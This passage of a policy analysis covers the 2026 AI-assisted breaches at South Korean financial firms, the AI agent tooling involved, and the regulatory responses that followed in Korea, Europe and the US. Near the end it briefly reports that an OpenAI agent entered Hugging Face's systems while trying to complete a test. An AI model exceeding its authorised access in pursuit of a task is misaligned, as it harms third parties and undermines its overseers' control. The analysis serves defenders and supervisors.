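Faster exploits can change whether a bank should patch at once or test first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a break-in through the payroll program would cost a bank $20 million and a botched patch $1 million. Five days of testing lower the chance of a botched patch from 10% to 2%, which saves $80,000 on average. If criminals have a 0.2% chance of getting in during those five days, the wait costs $40,000 on average and the bank should test. If faster exploits raise that chance to 1%, the wait costs $200,000 on average and the bank should install the patch at once.

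Attackers use only a small share of published vulnerabilities, so most patches can still go through normal tests if the bank can identify the few that cannot wait. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends choosing them by evidence of exploitation, how exposed the system is and how much its failure would harm the business, rather than by severity score alone. However, a bank has to choose before it knows what attackers will do, and AI may make it worthwhile for them to use flaws they previously ignored.

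The calculation also covers only one bank's losses. If all forty-one banks skip the tests and the patch is faulty, salaries are late at all of them. The banks could divide the work, with a few testing each patch first and telling the others what they find.

A bank can also switch off the payroll service while it tests. Nobody can then break in through the service, and most customers would barely notice outside the last days of the month.

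## The South Korean bank breaches and supervisors' next steps, September to December 2026

On 30 September, three weeks after the BIS published the FSI paper, South Korea's Shinhan Bank confirmed a data breach. By early November, 37 South Korean financial firms had reported break-ins. The breaches are a useful check on the paper because neither of its two detailed cases, in Mexico and at Hugging Face, involved a bank.

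### What the intruders took

On 5 October, Park (2026) reported in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that the breaches had affected seven firms and more than 67,000 people. By 14 October the Financial Services Commission (FSC), South Korea's financial regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). By 5 November the count was 40 incidents at 37 firms and about 473,000 records (Do Su-hwa, 2026, *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*).

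Some of this growth came from the authorities using the attacker's internet addresses to look for break-ins at other firms, so the totals don't show how fast the attacks spread. But the attacks, which started at banks, had also reached securities firms and insurers by late October, according to Electronic Times' *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms* (2026).

The number of people affected varied widely between firms. Shinhan lost data on about 25,000 customers and Yegaram Savings Bank on about 40,000 people, together nearly all of the first count. KB Kookmin Bank, one of the best-known names on the list, reported 119 affected customers. The November count included ten electronic payment and similar firms, the largest group, along with five savings banks, five investment firms, four banks and three insurers.

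Reports disagree about what the stolen records contained. The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026) states that they included no names, national identification numbers or bank account numbers. Do Su-hwa lists all three among the commonly leaked items, and reports only that the authorities had found no leak of account passwords or similar data. Do Su-hwa's account is more likely to be correct, because the FSC had already confirmed in October that names and identification numbers had leaked.

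A thief who has a customer's name and identification number can pose convincingly as the customer's bank, but cannot empty the account with those details alone. On 6 October the authorities issued a consumer alert and began a month-long effort against fraud (Jun 2026, *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*).

Intruders also stole about 1 billion won, or roughly $745,000, from some small crypto exchanges, payment firms and online lending platforms. The money came mostly from accounts where the firms pool customers' funds, and no individual customer was known to have lost money. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) gives the figure as $737 million, which is a conversion error and about a thousand times too high.

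### The tools and the suspect

CrowdStrike traced a series of break-ins between late September and early October to servers that one attacker controlled, and published its findings on 7 October in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, an AI agent for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. A Chinese security engineer had released ARTEX as open-source software earlier in the year, with a notice against using it to test live systems, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report.

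ARTEX has to be connected to a separate AI model. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 through Claude Code sessions, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

Press reports featured Claude prominently, which may be misleading. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but if the sessions ran on GLM and Grok, Anthropic's own models may have done little of the work. Coker (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* that the attacker asked Claude for help finding groups that sell Korean data, but it is unclear which model answered. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

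CrowdStrike could reconstruct so much because the attacker had left session histories and other files in open directories. In one session, the user had asked for a security researcher's résumé with personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably the attacker's.

CrowdStrike did not attribute the attacks to any known group. It had only "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, which was less certainty than some headlines suggested. It cited the Chinese prompts and the choice of ARTEX. The prompts are reasonable evidence of the attacker's language, but anyone can download ARTEX. A résumé can also be invented or written for somebody else. A man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report told Reuters that he knew nothing about the matter.

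By mid-October the Korean authorities had not confirmed CrowdStrike's account and were still investigating whether the same attacker was behind the breaches and whether AI was involved, as Do Su-hwa (2026) reports in *금융권 해킹사고 16곳·10만건 유출⋯금융위, 보안체계 전면 재점검*. At the end of October, Lim Jong-in, who chairs the AI committee at Soongsil University, cautioned against drawing conclusions about who was responsible, according to Lee (2026) in *Fines won't fix problem*. CrowdStrike's evidence covers one campaign of a few weeks, and some of the 40 incidents may have been unrelated to it.

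### How much the AI did

Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, described the person behind the campaign as relatively unskilled. When a reporter asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers answered "All of it", as Moon (2026) reports in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. According to Meyers, the AI found flaws in websites and carried out SQL injection, a decades-old type of attack on the database behind a website.

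CrowdStrike's written conclusion was more restrained, and referred to AI tools used "alongside traditional offensive capabilities". It seems safer to rely on. In the Mexican breach, too, the attacker had done part of the work by hand.

Meyers put equal emphasis on the victims' defences, saying in the same interview that "poor hygiene on those systems enabled the attack to be successful". The attacker had mostly got in through supporting systems, such as a service where loan brokers track applications and a mobile system for a bank's employees. A bank that tests its core banking system every year but never tests the brokers' website leaves attackers an easier way in.

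Other evidence from the same weeks supports Meyers. The authorities had 555 financial firms check themselves against a 12-item emergency list by 8 October, and 130 (23.4%) fell short. The common failings were missing patches, poor control of systems that their makers no longer support, and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. The true share may be higher, because a firm that has lost track of a system will not report it. Seo Ji-yun (2026), in *AI 해킹 비상… 은행 4777건 취약점 드러났다*, reports that 4,777 vulnerabilities were found at South Korean banks, some of which the banks had left open for a long time.

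### The FSI paper's claims and the Korean case

If CrowdStrike is right about the tools, AI let somebody with limited skills attack many firms in a short time, and ordinary precautions would probably have stopped much of it. Both points support the argument made by Crisanto and colleagues.

The case also suggests that the most capable models matter less to a poorly defended firm than the FSI paper's emphasis on them implies. DeepSeek v4.1-flash is probably not among the strongest models available. An earlier DeepSeek model failed every attempt at AISI's simulated company network, but an untested website is a much easier target, and a modest model was apparently enough. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview could not have prevented these attacks.

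The paper's best-known claim, that the window for repairs has shrunk from weeks to minutes, remains untested. Neither CrowdStrike nor the FSC is reported to have said when the flaws were discovered or when patches became available, so the window can't be measured. Some flaws may never have had a patch. If a bank or its contractor wrote the brokers' website, installing other companies' patches faster would not have helped, because no software maker would have supplied a fix and the bank could only have found the flaw by testing its own code.

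The attacker seems to have broken into one firm after another, and the breaches do not show trouble spreading through a shared provider. The ESRB would call this a systematic attack rather than a systemic one. The FSC's totals include stolen data and a fairly small sum of money, but no interruption of payments. The sale of identification numbers may be a serious problem for the customers affected, but it is not one for the financial system.

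The most difficult fact for the paper's argument is that the Korean authorities had already been pressing firms to meet existing requirements faster, as Crisanto and colleagues recommend. The Financial Supervisory Service, which inspects firms, had told them to fix basic gaps and beware of attacks by AI agents, according to Seong Jin-woo (2026), in *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진*. The FSC's secretary general, Shin Jin-chang, called it "deeply troubling" that firms still failed to meet basic requirements after repeated calls to do so.

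Critics put some of the blame on the authorities and parliament. Gu Yun-mo (2026) writes in *해킹 예상됐는데… 보안강화법 10개월째 국회 표류* that official guidelines on AI threats were useless in practice and that a parliamentary subcommittee had never discussed a bill on security spending. The case supports the BIS paper's choice of precautions but gives reason to doubt that letters and reminders are enough to get firms to take them.

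### What South Korea changed

The FSC announced a package of reforms on 5 November. The first part requires about 580 firms to check every system that outsiders can reach, including development and test systems, which firms often forget. Firms had until 30 November to check the systems on their registers, and have until 31 December to look for unregistered ones and review their internal controls. Firms do this work themselves first, and inspectors follow if the work looks poor or a serious flaw is found.

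A firm that finds a flaw serious enough to cause financial loss or a data leak must immediately suspend the affected service and block outside access. If the service is important and the firm cannot fix the flaw quickly, it may restart the service only with substitute protection and the chief executive's approval.

None of the supervisory texts from the spring and summer was this strict. In the payroll case, a Korean bank would have to take the program offline as soon as it confirmed the flaw, even on the day before salaries were due, unless its chief executive personally accepted the risk. The rule can disrupt service for customers, but a bank need not worry that its supervisor will object to an outage the supervisor required.

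Most of the other measures were still pending in early December:

| Measure | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent checks | Large firms have outside specialists look for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once | Draft rule, planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| Inventory | Every firm under the electronic finance law finds and lists all its IT assets | Same draft rule |
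| Repair orders | Firms that neglect important flaws receive an order, then penalty payments if they ignore it | Planned |
| Shared alerts | Large firms pass details of attacks to the whole sector through a joint system | Trial in December, full use planned for the first quarter of 2027 |
| Fines | Up to 3% of revenue after a security breach | Bill before a parliamentary subcommittee |
| Network separation | Firms may gradually connect internal networks to the internet | Task force to present a plan by the first quarter of 2027 |

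Under the draft rule, a firm is large if it has at least 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) in assets and at least 300 regular employees, as Ryu Tae-woong (2026) reports in *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*. The limit is understandable because outside checks cost money, but the October review found the most problems at payment firms and online lending platforms, many of which are probably too small for the twice-yearly check. These smaller firms would still have to list their systems.

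### The argument over fines

Lee Chan-jin, the governor of the Financial Supervisory Service, wants firms to be fined up to 3% of revenue if they neglect basic controls or known flaws and this leads to a breach. The bill for this fine stalled on 24 November, when the subcommittee could not agree on how to calculate the fine or when to excuse a firm. The subcommittee was due to discuss the bill again in December, according to Jeon Mi-ok (2026), in *국회 정무위, 해킹 금융사 '매출 3% 과징금' 법안 결론 못 내…내달 재논의*.

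The main dispute is whether to base fines on a company's total revenue or only on revenue related to the breach. The governing Democratic Party wants to use total revenue, while the opposition People Power Party fears excessive fines, as 이데일리's *금융사 해킹 과징금 3% 전금법…전체 매출 vs 관련 매출* (2026) reports. Suppose a bank earns 10 trillion won a year, including 500 billion from loans arranged by brokers, and an intruder gets in through the brokers' website. The maximum fine of 3% would be 300 billion won on total revenue and 15 billion on related revenue.

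The larger fine would get a board's attention. But breaches often start in minor systems, and a fine on total revenue could bear little relation to the harm done. It would also give a firm a reason not to look hard for break-ins. The excuse clause may matter more than the percentage, because a firm has a reason to work carefully if it knows this will count in its favour.

Lim Jong-in argued in his interview with Lee that fines and stricter rules alone would not solve the problem, because companies cannot manage such threats on their own. He called for a task force led by the president's office. His argument has some merit, particularly for small firms, but many of the failings found in October were missing patches and unmonitored systems, which a firm can fix itself.

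Before parliament acted, banks had also promised to spend more on AI-based security, and financial firms were considering more detailed security duties for senior executives from 2027 (Choi, 2026, *Financial firms weigh tougher cyber controls for executives*).

### Taking down an old barrier

Most of the package adds duties, but the plan for network separation removes the requirement that South Korean financial firms keep their internal networks apart from the internet. That requirement was introduced in 2013, after an attack disabled the computers of several banks and broadcasters. It makes it harder for an intruder to reach important systems, but it also prevents a bank's security staff from using a powerful AI model that runs on another company's computers, since the internal network cannot connect to it.

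In June, the FSC allowed temporary exceptions to the rule for AI security tools. It now wants to phase out the rule, starting with firms that manage cyber risk well. Its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, presented this as fighting AI attacks with AI. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, told Park that he would rather keep separation but vary its degree with the importance of the system, because each new outside connection gives attackers another possible way in.

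The breaches give some support to Hwang's position. The intruders got in mainly through systems that were already reachable from outside, which Meyers distinguished from the core banking platforms. Separation may well have helped confine the damage to those outer systems. Because the attack succeeded where separation did not apply, it would be a strange reason to remove separation everywhere. Relaxing it selectively, so that AI tools can monitor the network but not change payment systems, would bring much of the benefit of removing it.

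Another drawback has received less attention. A Korean bank that connects its defences to an American model also takes on sovereign access risk.

### Britain and the euro area

Britain continued to rely on cooperation, through a forum the Bank of England had launched in July. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026), last updated on 2 September, describes how large banks and operators of payment and trading systems meet with the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC to share their experience of using frontier AI for defence.

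The forum publishes some of its findings in articles and explicitly sets no new expectations. Only firms important to the whole financial system can join, so a small bank has to learn from the articles. These can help it choose tools, but the Bank warns that some of the content will go out of date.

The FCA reviewed several firms and found that they could not keep up with newly discovered flaws. The forum at least addresses that problem. If a large bank has learned to identify the urgent flaws, its method is more useful to other firms than another warning.

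In the euro area, regulators considered banks' use of AI as well as attacks on them. Nearly nine in ten of the area's large banks already used generative AI. In a speech on 30 September, Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB and chair of the ESRB, said that most uses of AI in finance still involved limited autonomy but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports her concern that risks could build up across many institutions in ways that regulators struggle to monitor.

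The deadline for those banks' action plans on AI-enabled attacks passed on 31 October, and the ECB has since been reviewing them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The ECB's latest yearly assessment of each bank found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of lenders, and nearly three quarters received poor scores, as Walker (2026) reports in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*.

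The 92% for euro area banks is not directly comparable with the 23.4% of Korean firms that fell short. The ECB's supervisors examine a bank in depth over a year and are likely to find a shortcoming at almost every bank, whereas the Korean figure comes from a short checklist completed within days. The share of poor scores is more informative than the 92%, and more worrying. If most banks score badly, the ECB will struggle to give each one close attention and will have to choose which banks to press hardest on their plans.

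By December some people in Europe thought the response was too slow. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reports calls for the authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. The second demand concerns a gap in the FSI paper's advice, which is mostly for banks and their supervisors. However quickly a bank installs patches, it depends on other companies to write them for the software they own. The next day iefimerida.gr's *Κίνδυνος τριπλού σοκ για το ευρωπαϊκό χρηματοπιστωτικό σύστημα* (2026) reported a new ESRB warning about financial stability, with a headline that referred to a "triple shock" and named cyberattacks and AI.

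### Questions from American regulators

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three leading US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks how they used advanced AI models. The regulators wanted to know whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents in their cyber defences and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

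The question about agents closely matches the FSI paper's additions. A bank that keeps an inventory of its agents, logs what they do and can stop them could answer it quickly.

The question about Chinese technology is more awkward because many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A bank that keeps one as a backup in case it loses access to a closed model may now have to justify it to its American supervisor. The regulators had not forbidden the technology or publicly explained their concern about it.

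Anand and colleagues also report that the Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks for better recovery plans, because officials feared that serious disruption could come sooner than they had expected. An executive at a large European bank worried about major damage within six months, or by about April 2027. These accounts come from unnamed people, so they are better evidence of how worried officials and bankers were than of how likely a crisis is. Better recovery plans, and practice at rebuilding systems, would still be useful whatever the timing.

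Insurers that sell cover against cyberattacks face an additional problem. Claims Journal reported that they were reviewing whether an autonomous AI system fits their policies' definition of an attacker, and who is liable for a loss it causes. The Korean campaign would be a fairly easy case, since a person chose the targets and wanted the money. The Hugging Face break-in would be harder, because OpenAI's agent entered another company's systems while trying to complete a test. A bank should find out which kind of incident its policy covers before it needs to make a claim.

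### Existing rules or new ones

Outside South Korea, authorities still relied mainly on existing rules, as Crisanto and colleagues had found in September. The Bank of England's forum created no duties, the ECB's action plans were based on DORA, and American regulators were collecting answers. Anand and colleagues' sources expected firmer guidance in some jurisdictions, and Britain's planned consultation on cyber and IT risk could lead to new requirements.

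South Korea has moved further, though its measures are still proposals. Its draft rule would bind firms, and the bill on fines would make neglect expensive. But most of the new duties are not specific to AI. Twice-yearly checks and a complete list of systems would be just as useful against an attacker working without AI. This is consistent with the FSI paper's view that supervisors do not need a separate rulebook for AI attacks, but it suggests that the existing rules need to change.

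The change also came after the breaches, when new rules were politically easier to introduce. Supervisors elsewhere have not had such an incident, though their banks may be no safer. With nearly three quarters of its banks scoring poorly, the ECB has about as much reason as the FSC to demand a complete inventory. The inventory requirement is probably the Korean measure that best addresses what went wrong in October, because a bank cannot test a loan brokers' website if it has forgotten that the site exists.
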